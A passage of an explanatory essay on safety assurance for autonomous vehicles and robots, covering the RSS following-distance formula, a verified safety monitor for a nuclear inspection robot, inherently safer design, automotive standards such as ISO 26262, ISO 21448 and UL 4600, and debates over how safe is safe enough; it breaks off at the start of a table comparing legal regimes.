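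Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a model of nominal safety, which concerns whether a car makes safe decisions when all its hardware and software work without error. Its developers distinguish this from functional safety, which concerns malfunctions and which they regard as necessary but not sufficient.

RSS does not rule out accidents. A car with others on every side cannot stop them from driving into it. The aim is that the car should never cause an accident and should leave room for other people's reasonable mistakes. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, list its five rules:

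- Do not hit anyone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something that others give and that nobody takes.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident whenever this is possible without causing another.

They also mention critics who object that the rules focus on keeping the car free of blame, when the goal should be to avoid accidents altogether.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, RSS gives a minimum following distance:

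d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

The formula covers the case where the car in front, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate of b_max. The car behind is travelling at v_r and has a response time of ρ seconds. In the worst case, it accelerates at its maximum rate, a, during that time. Then it brakes at a rate of at least b_min until it stops.

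The rear car covers v_r·ρ during the response time at its original speed, plus ½·a·ρ² from accelerating. At the end of the response time its speed is v_r + ρ·a, and it needs a distance of (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) to stop from that speed. The formula subtracts v_f²/(2·b_max), the distance the front car travels while it brakes. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

For example, two cars both travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and it can then brake at 6 metres per second squared. The front car can brake at 8. The rear car covers 10 metres at its original speed, 0.25 metres more because it accelerates, and 36.75 metres while it brakes, for a total of 47 metres. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 22 metres.

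Now suppose it rains and both cars brake half as well. The table gives the distance needed in this case and two others, with everything else unchanged.

| Rear car can brake at (m/s²) | Front car can brake at (m/s²) | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 22.0 m |
| 3 | 4 | 33.75 m |
| 3 | 3 | 17.1 m |
| 3 | 8 | 58.75 m |

If nobody changes the values in the program, the rear car will keep following at 22 metres when it needs 33.75. The program is still correct, and any proof about its arithmetic still holds. But if the front car brakes fully, the rear car will hit it while travelling about 7 metres per second (26 km/h) faster.

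A slippery road does not always require a longer gap. If both cars can brake at only 3 m/s², 17.1 metres is enough, because the front car also takes a long way to stop. The danger comes when the front car grips the road much better than the one behind, perhaps because it has winter tyres. Engineers can measure their own car's response time, limit its acceleration, and estimate its braking from the road surface and the tyres, but they have no good way to find out how well another car can brake.

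The cautious option is to assume the worst of everyone, as in the last row of the table. But if a car leaves a gap of nearly 59 metres at 72 km/h, other drivers will keep moving into it, and the car will have to drop back each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to avoid such overly defensive driving because it confuses people and blocks traffic. They want companies to agree with regulators on what values to assume for the road and other drivers. Stronger assumptions make the car more useful, but they also leave more situations in which it is unsafe.

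### A robot with a proof

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) gives an example of a proof about a real robot, a four-wheeled machine for inspecting nuclear sites. Its navigation software uses methods that nobody can fully verify, and sometimes steers the robot too close to objects. The researchers therefore added a separate safety system that is small enough to verify and can overrule the navigation software.

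The robot had to stop immediately when it detected an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The safety system is a very short program that acts on "beliefs", which are statements it stores and treats as true. If the robot's shortest lidar reading falls below 5 centimetres, the program stores the belief that the robot is too close. It then sends a command to stop and stores the belief that the robot has stopped.

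The researchers checked this program with a model checker, a tool that works through every possible run of a program. They proved that whenever the program believes the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped.

This property is much weaker than the requirement. "Eventually" sets no deadline, because the model checker could not handle explicit times, so a program that waited an hour would also pass. The proof also covers only the program's beliefs about the obstacle and about having stopped. In the published code, the belief that the robot has stopped follows directly from the command to stop, and no sensor confirms it. The indicator at Three Mile Island had the same weakness. To get from this property to the requirement, an engineer has to add to W that the lidar sees every obstacle, that the command reaches the wheels in time, and that the robot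 can stop in the space it has left. At 1 metre per second, stopping within 5 centimetres takes a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared even with an instant response, which is more than the hard-braking car reaches in the RSS example.

A second, smaller proof covers the node that passes speed commands to the wheels. Benjumea and colleagues proved that it sends a speed of zero when the safety system has requested a stop and otherwise forwards the navigation software's commands unchanged. They proved this for a model of the node written in a language made for verification, because the node itself is in Python.

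The researchers acknowledge that the main proof does not account for errors of perception, delayed messages or unreliable motors. It does not show that stopping is safe, since a robot can stop in a hazardous place. It also does not establish the safety of the whole robot, which depends on how the navigation software and the safety system affect each other. In the prototype, the two shared a lidar and a computer, although the design calls for separate ones. The researchers add that a simple hardware cut-off could do the same job as this version, which they built to prepare for harder tasks, such as guiding the robot back to a door.

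The tests supplied some of the evidence that the proof could not. In simulation, the navigation software brought the robot too close to walls and objects so often that the researchers had to adjust its settings, and the safety system still had to step in several times afterwards. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels into the moving robot's path, and it stopped every time. The laboratory tests provide some evidence about how the lidar and motors perform, at least in that laboratory.

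### What proofs can and cannot show

A proof is useful even though it applies only to its model, because it covers every case within that model, including those no tester would think of trying. Mobileye's researchers turned to formal models partly because showing a very low accident rate by driving alone would take an impractical number of miles.

Proofs also force people to write down their assumptions. Jackson considers it vital to describe the environment and to check the description with people who know it well. Once an assumption is written down, a company can test it, monitor it while the system runs, or make somebody responsible for keeping it true. For example, a fleet operator who reads that the following distance depends on braking at 6 metres per second squared can measure the brakes on a wet road and increase the distance when it rains. If the number appears in the code without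 explanation, the operator has no reason to measure anything. Sogokon and colleagues describe a common way to formalise this, in which designers state their assumptions about the environment in a contract that guarantees the system's behaviour only while those assumptions hold.

Explicit assumptions also help after an accident. Investigators can ask whether the machine violated S, whether W was false, or whether R never followed from S and W. Each of these failures requires a different repair.

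But a proof about a model applies to the real system only as far as the model matches it. Sogokon and colleagues discuss a project that checked whether the control system of an unmanned aircraft obeyed the British *Rules of the Air*. The researchers translated three short passages of the roughly 15,000-word rules into logic, including the rule that two aircraft meeting head-on must both turn right. The result depends on whether the translation matches the meaning of the English and whether the model matches the aircraft. Logic alone cannot establish either, because the English text and the aircraft are not formal objects.

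Listing the assumptions is harder still. Jackson explains that a computer behaves like a formal system because engineers carefully built it to. Nobody has done this for the rest of the world, and any general statement about it may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

The RSS formula assumes a limit on how quickly the front car can slow down. Braking stays within that limit, but a car that runs into a stationary lorry stops almost at once. Its stopping distance then falls from 25 metres to nearly zero, and the car behind needs a gap of 47 metres instead of 22. Engineers could add to W that the front car does not hit anything. They could go on to make equally reasonable additions for a front car that sheds its load or rolls backwards down a hill, but the list would still be incomplete.

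The machine may also change the world that its designers described. Jackson asks for a description of the environment as it will be once the machine is operating, and he warns that some of the changes are very hard to predict, notoriously those in traffic and human habits. If drivers learn that driverless cars always leave a generous gap and brake when somebody cuts in, more drivers will cut in, and an assumption about them that was true on the first day may be false a year later.

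It is hard to judge how much this limit matters in practice. Aquaplaning was a known hazard in 1993, Uber knew about jaywalkers, and the Ariane engineers could have looked up their rocket's trajectory. In all three cases, someone could have written down the assumption and found it false before the accident, which is a strong argument for making assumptions explicit. However, investigators can nearly always name the false assumption afterwards, so well-known accidents probably make such assumptions look easier to find than they are.

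The task is easiest where people control the surroundings. Benjumea and colleagues recommend their method for bounded, structured places with well-defined hazards, such as nuclear sites. Public roads are not bounded in this way, but a company can restrict its cars to an operational design domain of dry streets and daylight. This removes many assumptions about ice and darkness from the list but adds the assumption that the cars will never be outside that domain.

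## Can safety be built into the system itself?

Designers can rely on fewer assumptions about a machine's surroundings by keeping it inside a limited area or by building it so that it could do little harm anywhere. With the second approach, they would not have to predict who might step in front of the machine, and safety would start to look like a property of the machine itself, like its weight. Chemical engineers took up this approach seriously after an explosion in England.

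### What you don't have can't leak

In 1974, flammable liquid leaked from a chemical plant at Flixborough and formed a vapour cloud that exploded. Trevor Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* why plants of this type were so dangerous. The process was inefficient because only a little of the liquid reacted on each pass, and the plant had to keep recirculating the rest. It therefore held a large stock of hot liquid under pressure, which turned to vapour and spray as soon as it escaped.

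Engineers had usually dealt with hazards by adding protective equipment. Kletz, who then worked for the chemical company ICI, wanted them to ask first whether they needed the hazard at all. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers traces the approach to his 1977 lecture "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". A plant can hold less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, use it in a less dangerous form, or do without the hazardous equipment or operation. Waterworks, for example, can control the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. If the controls go wrong and inject too much carbon dioxide, the excess does not dissolve, so the water cannot become too acidic.

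The gas that leaked at Bhopal, India, in 1984 was methyl isocyanate, which the plant produced as an ingredient for its final product. Storing it was convenient but not essential. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, if the plant had used the chemical as soon as it was made, a burst pipe could have released a few kilograms at most, compared with the hundred tons that could escape from a storage tank.

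Kletz also warns against confusing inherent safety with passive protection, which works without being switched on. A water spray is active because someone or something has to turn it on, and its valves may stick. Fire insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or workers may remove it for maintenance and not put it back. A material that does not burn needs neither kind of protection. On a robot, a program that limits the speed is like the water spray, and a motor too weak to exceed the limit is closer to the material that does not burn.

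The general standard for machinery, ISO 12100, puts these measures in a fixed order. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of its next edition, requires designers to work through three steps:

1. **Inherently safe design.** Remove the hazard or reduce the risk by changing the machine, for instance by widening a gap so that it cannot crush a hand.
2. **Safeguarding.** Add guards and protective devices, such as a fence, against the hazards that remain.
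3. **Information for use.** Warn people about the risk that is left and tell them how to work with it.

Only the first step can eliminate a hazard. ISO also puts it first because safety built into the machine's design is likely to stay effective, whereas guards can fail, people find ways round them, and users may not follow instructions. Reliability is part of this step too, because a machine that rarely jams gives workers fewer reasons to reach into it.

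*Safe Design*, by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006), gives probably the best argument for building safety in. Hansson distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown and even the possible outcomes may be. He would fit lifeboats even to a ship calculated to be practically unsinkable, because the calculation may be wrong. Hansson and Niklas Möller, in his thesis *Safety and decision-making*, both conclude that safety engineering has to deal with uncertainty as well as risk.

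Removing a hazard deals with uncertainty even better than adding a last barrier such as lifeboats. A plant without toxic gas cannot leak it in a way nobody foresaw. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the field's literature and makes this approach, inherently safe design, one of its four main categories. Inherently safe design should appeal particularly to the designers of autonomous systems, because a physical limit on the harm a machine can do still applies when one of their assumptions is false.

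### How much energy does it carry?

One such limit is on kinetic energy, which a designer can reduce by making the moving parts lighter or slower. The energy is half the mass times the square of the speed:

E = ½·m·v²

A 30 kg delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second (5.4 km/h) has about 34 joules of kinetic energy, roughly as much as a 3.5 kg bag of potatoes gains by falling one metre. A 2,000 kg car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) has 225,000 joules, more than 6,600 times as much. The car would have to slow to less than 0.7 km/h to have the same energy as the robot.

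The software in the car and the robot may make the same mistake and classify a child as a shadow. The car can kill the child, while the robot will probably cause a bruise or a fall. If the robot's motor can't drive it faster than 1.5 metres per second, the injury will probably be this minor whatever caused the mistake, including causes nobody has thought of. No amount of testing of the car's software gives such a guarantee.

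But the 34-joule figure holds only on level ground. If the robot rolls down a slope and drops one metre in height, gravity can add up to 294 joules, nearly nine times that amount. A flight of stairs would add more. The robot's maximum energy therefore depends on the ground as well as on its built-in motor limit.

Nor does a low energy limit prevent harm that comes from someone else's energy. Imagine that the robot stops halfway up a wheelchair ramp and a wheelchair user has to go round by the road, among cars. Or it stops on a rail crossing, and its owner runs onto the track to fetch it. The robot is light, slow and perfectly still in both cases, and the danger comes from the traffic. (A stopped driverless car can create the same kind of hazard on a larger scale.)

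### Robots that touch people

In factories, designers have turned the idea into limits on force and pressure. Industrial robots traditionally work behind fences. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, describes an alternative called power and force limiting, in which a robot may touch a worker but not hard enough to injure them. The limits are now part of the international robot standard, ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition incorporated an earlier specification for robots that share space with people. *More safety for humans and machines*, an interview published by the sensor manufacturer SICK, calls the limits a basis for designing such applications safely.

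The limits cover pressure as well as force because the same push can be harmless or harmful depending on the area it acts on. A robot that pushes with 100 newtons through a pad of 10 square centimetres exerts a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. If it pushes equally hard through a metal edge of 0.1 square centimetres, the pressure is 100 times higher. Designers can therefore make a robot safer by rounding and padding it, without changing its software.

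The standard relaxes some requirements based on properties of the robot alone. According to IDEC, which sells safety equipment, the 2025 edition sorts robots into two classes by mass, force and speed. The weaker and slower robots are expected to endanger operators less, so the requirements for their control systems are lighter.

Even so, the contact limits depend on more than the robot. A face tolerates less force than a thigh. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the standard that covers complete installations, also sets separate limits for two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the robot hits someone who can move away. In quasi-static contact, it presses a part of the body against something solid, such as a table. An arm running the same program can therefore meet the limit in an open space but exceed it next to a wall.

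Safety also depends on who is near the robot. The standard is written for workplaces that keep the public out and allow only working adults near the robot. Respecting the limits in such a factory does not show that a robot is safe in a nursery school. The standard also excludes robots on mobile platforms, so it does not cover a delivery robot on a public pavement, both because the robot is mobile and because the public is present.

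A robot's safety also depends on what it holds. ISO compares handling a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with handling a large, harmless box of paper tissues. The committee avoids the term "collaborative robot", which manufacturers use freely in their advertising, because a robot alone cannot be validated as collaborative. Only the whole application can be, including the workpiece, the program and the equipment around the robot. The committee that wrote the contact limits evidently did not think that a robot that was safe in one job would necessarily be safe in the next.

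### "Intrinsically safe"

Electrical engineers call equipment for explosive atmospheres *intrinsically safe* if its circuits carry too little energy to ignite the surrounding gas, even when certain faults occur. An ordinary instrument might instead sit in a box strong enough to contain an explosion. The name seems to imply that safety can be built into the equipment itself, and ISO lists intrinsically safe equipment among its examples of inherently safe design.

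Whether a spark can ignite a gas depends on the gas, so certifiers approve the equipment for named groups of gases. Propane represents one group, and another includes hydrogen, which ignites from a much weaker spark. An instrument approved only for the propane group may be unsafe in a room full of hydrogen, though nothing inside it has changed. The approval also covers only ignition. If an intrinsically safe gas detector gives a false reading, someone relying on it may still enter a room where they cannot breathe.

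### Intrinsic and relational properties

Philosophers call a property intrinsic if a thing has it regardless of what else exists, and extrinsic or relational if it depends on other things. A common test is whether perfect duplicates must share the property. Two identical robots must have the same mass, so mass is intrinsic. Being the heaviest object in the room is extrinsic, because one robot could share a room with something heavier while the other does not.

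Safety is harder to classify because it resembles a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a robot can be safe around people while it stands in an empty warehouse. Several philosophers, including David Lewis, have held that all dispositions are intrinsic. On that view, a safe robot would be safe because of what it is made of and how it works.

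Jennifer McKitrick argued in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) that some dispositions depend on an object's surroundings. A key has the power to open a particular door. If someone changes the lock, the key loses that power even though the key itself has not changed. An identical key in a town with the old lock would still have it. She treats vulnerability the same way, since a city may become more or less vulnerable when defences outside it change.

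A system's safety in operation depends partly on its environment, just as a key's power to open a door depends partly on the lock, an example McKitrick uses in "A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions". Two identical robots, one in a factory and one in a nursery school, have the same mass, top speed and padding, but they are not equally safe. Similarly, the guidance software that Ariane 5 took over from Ariane 4 had worked on the older rocket but failed on the newer one, whose higher horizontal velocity produced a value too large for the software to convert.

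Seungbae Park argues against both her examples and her definition in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*. A defender of intrinsic dispositions can also describe the key's power more carefully, as a power to open locks of a certain shape. The key keeps this power wherever it goes and whatever happens to the door. Similarly, both robots may have the property "would not injure a healthy adult it bumps into on level ground". That property is intrinsic, or very nearly so, and a manufacturer can build it in, test for it and sell it with the robot.

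This reply preserves intrinsic safety by including the surroundings in the description. Somebody still has to find out whether the robot will meet healthy adults on level ground, which is Jackson's environment assumption W in another form. An engineer has to examine both the robot and the place whichever side of the philosophical dispute is right, so leaving the dispute open does little practical harm.

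Any claim of built-in safety has to answer a question Hansson raises, "safe against what?" People normally hold a bridge's designers responsible if it collapses. But people also fall from bridges, throw things from them onto passing boats and use them to commit suicide. A bridge could be extremely strong without reducing any of these dangers, and designers have not traditionally considered most of them their responsibility.

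Safety can still be built in to a useful degree, because some of the conditions it depends on are far easier to meet than others. A plant that contains no methyl isocyanate cannot release it, whatever the weather or the management. A guarantee that a machine will not injure an adult on level ground applies in many places, while a guarantee that it will not hit anyone who uses the crosswalk applies in rather few. Inherently safe design increases the range of surroundings in which a machine is safe, sometimes enormously. Kletz preferred to call such plants inherently *safer*, and he denied that their designs were a recipe for complete safety.

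### The price in usefulness

In the chemical industry, removing a hazard can save money. Smaller stocks of dangerous liquid need smaller vessels, and Kletz notes that much of the progress came from efforts to cut costs. The large stock in plants like Flixborough resulted from an inefficient process, and the stock at Bhopal was kept for convenience, so a company could make its product without either.

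Even so, companies were slow to change. One invention, called Higee, replaced distillation equipment with compact rotating machines that held much less liquid and could halve the equipment's cost. Few companies bought it, partly because operating managers doubted that rotating machines would be reliable. Higee had more moving parts than the equipment it replaced, but Kletz judged it considerably safer on balance, because a breakdown matters less when there is little liquid to leak.

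A driverless car is harder to make safe because the speed and mass that make it dangerous also make it useful. Passengers want to travel quickly in a sturdy vehicle. At 0.7 km/h, the car would do about as little harm in a collision as the delivery robot, but it would be too slow for passengers.

Adler and Klaes (2022) reach a similar judgement about autonomous machines in general in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, a paper from ExamAI, a German project on how to test and audit AI. They consider inherently safe design reasonable as long as it does not limit a machine's usefulness too much, but say that it does so "very often". In their example, permanently restricting the speed and force of a robot arm's gripper makes the arm safer for people working beside it but means it gets less done. One example is little support for "very often", though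 others are easy to think of, such as a rescue robot too weak to lift rubble.

The alternative is to slow the arm only when a person is nearby. This recovers most of the lost speed, but safety then depends on detecting the person. An infrared camera can detect a worker only if body heat shows through the worker's clothes. A mobile robot that swerves around people instead of stopping must also predict where they will go. In an open work yard, it may meet cyclists its designers never considered. Adler and Klaes warn that such functions bring back the difficulty of listing every assumption about the surroundings.

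The error rates are also discouraging. Adler and Klaes estimate that models for common classification tasks misclassify between one case in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers apply many of the usual precautions. The strictest level in functional safety standards allows a safety function to fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. Not every function has to meet that level, and newer models may do better on particular tasks, but the safety that a weak motor provides does not depend on classification.

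Designers can still set a partial limit where a complete one would make the machine useless. If a car's top speed on residential streets falls from 15 to 10 metres per second, a 3-kilometre trip at top speed takes five minutes instead of three minutes and 20 seconds. The car's kinetic energy at that speed falls from 225,000 joules to 100,000, which is still easily enough to kill a pedestrian, but the car needs less than half the distance to brake.

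## How do standards and laws separate the two?

A car light and slow enough to be harmless is not much use, so carmakers have to control hazards they cannot eliminate through design. The industry's standards divide this work by the cause of the hazard. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and ISO 21448 the shortcomings of a system that has not malfunctioned. UL 4600 covers the argument that a whole driverless vehicle is safe enough to operate.

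Suppose a camera behind a car's windscreen films the lane markings, and lane-keeping software uses the pictures to correct the steering when the car drifts. Engineers would examine this camera differently under each standard.

### If the camera breaks

Under ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), engineers ask what happens if the camera, its wiring or its software malfunctions. For example, a memory fault might freeze the picture. The software would then keep steering by an image of road the car had already passed, and on a country road it might steer into oncoming traffic.

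The engineers give each hazard of this kind three ratings:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could do harm. It runs from E0 (practically never) to E4 (on almost every drive).
- **Controllability** is how easily the driver or other people involved could still prevent the harm. It runs from C0 (generally easy) to C3 (fewer than 90 percent of drivers would manage it).

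The ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which sets how rigorous the design and testing must be. The standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the ratings. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower totals, a company's ordinary quality management is enough.

Steering into oncoming traffic rates S3, and driving on country roads is common enough for E4. If the steering motor is weak, nearly every driver can hold the wheel straight against it, so the third rating is C1. The total is then 8, which corresponds to level B. If the motor can overpower the driver, the third rating is C3 and the level rises to D.

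The C1 rating assumes a person has their hands on the wheel. If nobody is driving, a weak motor no longer helps, and Koopman and Widen call the rating "potentially problematic" for such vehicles. To be cautious, engineers could rate every hazard C3, but the rating would then no longer separate easy cases from hard ones. The car also has to do what the driver would have done after the malfunction, such as noticing the drift and pulling over. These functions can malfunction too, so engineers have to rate them as well.

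C1 may be optimistic even with a driver. The FIA, the world motoring federation, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that people mistake hands-free systems for self-driving ones and pay less attention to the road.

ISO 26262 also rests on the large assumption that a function is safe if it works as intended. Uber's car in Tempe killed a pedestrian while doing much of what its designers intended.

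### If the camera works and the sun is low

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), written to complement ISO 26262, covers hazards that can arise when nothing has broken. For example, the sun on a winter morning may shine straight into a camera's lens and fill most of the picture with glare, so the software mistakes a shining strip of wet tar for a lane marking.

ISO calls the underlying weakness a *functional insufficiency*. It may be an insufficiency of specification, if nobody wrote down that the camera must cope with low sun, or a performance insufficiency, if somebody did but the camera can't cope. Either kind can lie dormant until a *triggering condition*, here the low sun, activates it. The camera then passes on a false lane position, and the car steers out of its lane. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on what else is on the road and whether the driver regains control in time.

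ISO concedes that one could classify functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, which returns to the old argument about the word "failure". ISO keeps the two categories separate because their remedies differ. Replacing the camera with an identical one would fix a frozen picture but not the glare.

Drivers are part of the analysis. In one of ISO's examples, a car has a second camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm then requires a triggering condition for each camera and an inattentive driver. The triggering conditions may have a common cause, which would make this combination more likely than if they were independent. For example, when low sun blinds the lane camera, the driver may also put on sunglasses, which may prevent the second camera from seeing the driver's eyes.

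Engineers using the standard sort scenarios into four areas, according to whether they know about a scenario and whether it is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Clear markings on a dry road at noon | Low sun ahead on a wet road |
| **Unknown** | An unfamiliar road surface that the camera happens to read correctly | An unfamiliar road surface that the camera misreads |

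Engineers aim to shrink both hazardous areas. For the known hazards, they can improve the camera, switch lane keeping off when the sun is low, or hand control back to the driver, and then test whether the change worked. They have to search for the unknown ones, for instance by driving test cars for long periods. Each discovery turns an unknown scenario into a known one, but the engineers can never show that no unknown hazards remain. They have to argue that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, which might be a maximum number of accidents per kilometre derived from traffic statistics.

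The 2022 text also added a clause on the operation phase, so companies are supposed to keep looking for such scenarios after customers have the car. It is still the first full edition, though ISO lists it as "to be revised". A hacker who blinds the camera through the car's network is a different hazard from low sun or a frozen picture, and a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers it.

### If nobody is driving

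UL 4600 is specific to autonomous vehicles, so it does not apply to the camera while a driver supervises it. If a company fits the same camera to a driverless shuttle, its engineers have to write a safety case for the whole shuttle. That case should cover the frozen picture and the low sun, along with operational questions such as who cleans the windscreen and whether the shuttle should run on a bright winter morning when its route heads east.

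Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600 is broader than the ISO standards in several ways. It counts harm to animals, property and the environment as losses. It also strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle, whereas carmakers who follow ISO 26262 tend to check that each hazard is acceptable separately. For example, if a shuttle has 50 independent hazards and each causes an injury once in 100 million hours, the shuttle as a whole causes one every 2 million hours.

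The standard also requires *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements taken in service to check whether the safety case still holds. The shuttle's operator might count how often the camera fails to detect the lane per 1,000 kilometres and compare that rate with the one the engineers assumed. This makes UL 4600 better suited to a changing environment than a standard whose requirements end at release.

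The weakness of UL 4600 is that the people who write the safety case also decide what "safe" means in it. The standard gives them long lists of things to consider, but a company could still choose criteria that are easy to meet.

### A safety case built around its surroundings

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026), provides a structure for such arguments that is not limited to cars. It includes reusable patterns that engineers fill in for their own system.

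The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. The two supporting claims are that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it stays safe outside that context.

Engineers define the context by starting with what the system can do by itself. An office robot, for example, may deliver packages but rely on a person to load them. They then write an operational domain model, which for a car is the ODD. An office model that lists only "doors" is inadequate if some of the doors are glass, because lidar may not detect them. A model for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area should list children and adults separately. But too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable, because the number of combinations grows quickly with each added feature. Ten features with three values each give 59,049 combinations, and fifteen give more than 14 million.

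Next, the engineers describe scenarios within the model, such as a robot and an office worker approaching the same corner from different corridors. They look for those in which the robot's decision could lead to harm and specify how the robot must operate to prevent it. They then derive requirements for each subsystem from these specifications and collect evidence that the subsystems meet them.

Much of this would be familiar to any safety engineer. The main addition for autonomy is a demand for evidence about the analysis itself. SACE users have to argue that their description of the context is complete and detailed enough, and support that argument with reviews, simulations and field data. In Jackson's terms, they have to justify W, the statements about the world, rather than simply assume them as premises.

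Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario for an urban street. Their guidance covers only the work before deployment and leaves later work and the definition of "sufficiently safe" to others.

### Should the environment be part of the definition?

SACE keeps the usual definition of a safety case, in which a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Koopman and Widen propose removing the environment from this definition. They base their proposal on four jobs that a human driver does and that are lost when a car has no driver. They think the standards only partly cover each of these jobs.

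Under ISO 21448, developers are supposed to find enough of the hazardous scenarios before release. This may be impossible if the hazards are *heavy-tailed*, meaning numerous but individually very rare. If 1,000 hazards each turn up once in 100 million kilometres, together they produce a dangerous encounter every 100,000 kilometres. A developer who tests for 10 million kilometres will probably meet about 95 of them. Even if the developer fixes all 95, the rest will produce an encounter about every 110,000 kilometres.

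**Operating limits.** A definition that stops at the edge of the ODD leaves nobody responsible for keeping the vehicle inside.

A robotaxi joins a city's traffic and emergency services in a combination that nobody designed. Koopman and Widen doubt that a vehicle's developers could analyse every hazard this combination creates. They would rather set rules for the vehicle's behaviour, such as pulling out of the traffic lane when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if the software detects no risk of a collision. Another rule might be to avoid a street where a robotaxi has already got stuck.

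Some legal and ethical duties apply even when breaking them would not increase risk. A car designed to roll through stop signs when the junction looks empty might conceivably cause fewer rear-end collisions, but it would still be breaking the law.

One proposal is to treat safety as meeting a set of constraints. Low risk would be one constraint, and the others would come from everyone with a stake in the vehicle's behaviour.

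| Term | Current definitions | Koopman and Widen's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Free of unreasonable risk (ISO 26262), or of acceptable risk as the safety case defines it (UL 4600) | Meets all safety constraints, as a safety case shows |
| Risk | Probability of harm or loss, combined with its severity | Probability of a loss or a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders |
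| Harm or loss | Injury to people (ISO 26262), or also damage to property, animals and the environment (UL 4600) | Any adverse outcome, including harm to society at large |
| Safety case | A valid case that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment | A sound argument that safety engineering has ensured that the system meets a comprehensive set of constraints |

The change from "valid" to "sound" is a small improvement. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. An argument that a car is safe because people cross only at crosswalks can be valid, but it is not sound, because people also cross elsewhere and the car could kill them.

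Treating safety as a set of constraints makes it harder to ignore people outside the vehicle, but developers still cannot list every constraint, just as they cannot list every hazard. Koopman and Widen note that some constraints may come from court cases that have not happened yet. Stakeholders may also want incompatible things. A fire department may want stranded cars to move out of the way immediately, while a pedestrian lying under one needs it to stay still.

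Another good reason to keep the environment in the definition is that a claim about a stated environment can be tested. If the claim is that a camera finds the lane on dry roads when the sun is more than ten degrees above the horizon, a tester knows where to go and what would prove it wrong. A claim that the camera is acceptably safe whatever the surroundings is easy to refute, but it is hard to say what evidence would be enough to support it. A stated environment also lets a company begin with a modest service and a modest claim, and lets outsiders see when the company has gone beyond the stated limits.

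A company could use the boundary as an excuse. If a car crashes in a sudden downpour, the company can say that its safety claim never covered rain. SACE avoids this by requiring an argument for what happens outside the context as well as inside it. It therefore offers a way to get what Koopman and Widen want without deleting the phrase.

They have a reply, although it is about reinterpreting definitions generally. Companies that want to comply cheaply will choose the cheapest reading of a definition, so good guidance is no substitute for a good definition. This seems right, but it is not a reason to leave the environment out. A definition could require a safety case to state the environment and to show what keeps the system in it and what happens if it gets out. The claim would still be testable, and no one could ignore what happens outside the stated environment.

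### How safe is safe enough?

The phrase "absence of unreasonable risk" appears throughout the car industry's standards. ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable if people would judge it unacceptable in a certain context, according to society's moral concepts, but it does not specify who makes that judgment or when.

Many companies prefer a *positive risk balance*, which means that automated vehicles do less harm overall than human drivers would. Koopman and Widen trace the idea to a 2017 report by an ethics commission for the German transport ministry, and note that the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise made it their main safety message.

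The two criteria can lead to different conclusions. Koopman and Widen imagine vehicles that halve the number of road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. If 100 people now die each year, 20 of them pedestrians, then 50 would die after the change, 40 of them pedestrians. With 50 fewer deaths a year, the risk balance would be positive by a wide margin. But the benefit would go to people in vehicles while pedestrians would be in twice as much danger, and many would call that risk unreasonable.

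A positive risk balance is attractive because it gives outsiders a number they can check once there is enough driving to compare, and because it counts the harm caused by delay. If regulators rejected the vehicles in this example, 50 more people would die each year, so rejecting them is not obviously the more ethical choice.

The comparison depends heavily on the baseline, though. The average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted people, old cars, and roads that a robotaxi may never use. Suppose human-driven cars have ten injury crashes in every 10 million kilometres, while careful, sober drivers of similar cars on the robotaxi's roads have six. A robotaxi with eight is safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful ones. Its operator could advertise a positive risk balance, even though a passenger who switched from a taxi with a careful driver would be at greater risk.

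A positive risk balance is probably best used as a minimum requirement. A fleet that does more harm than the drivers it replaces is hard to defend, but one that does less may still behave dangerously in ways its operator could fix. Koopman and Widen allow for this by listing both criteria among the constraints that a safety case might have to meet. Lawmakers have also begun to combine the two.

### What the law checks, and when

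In late 2026, the main legal systems still divide the work between approval and use in quite different ways.

| Law | Before the vehicle is on the market | While it is in use |
|---|---|---|
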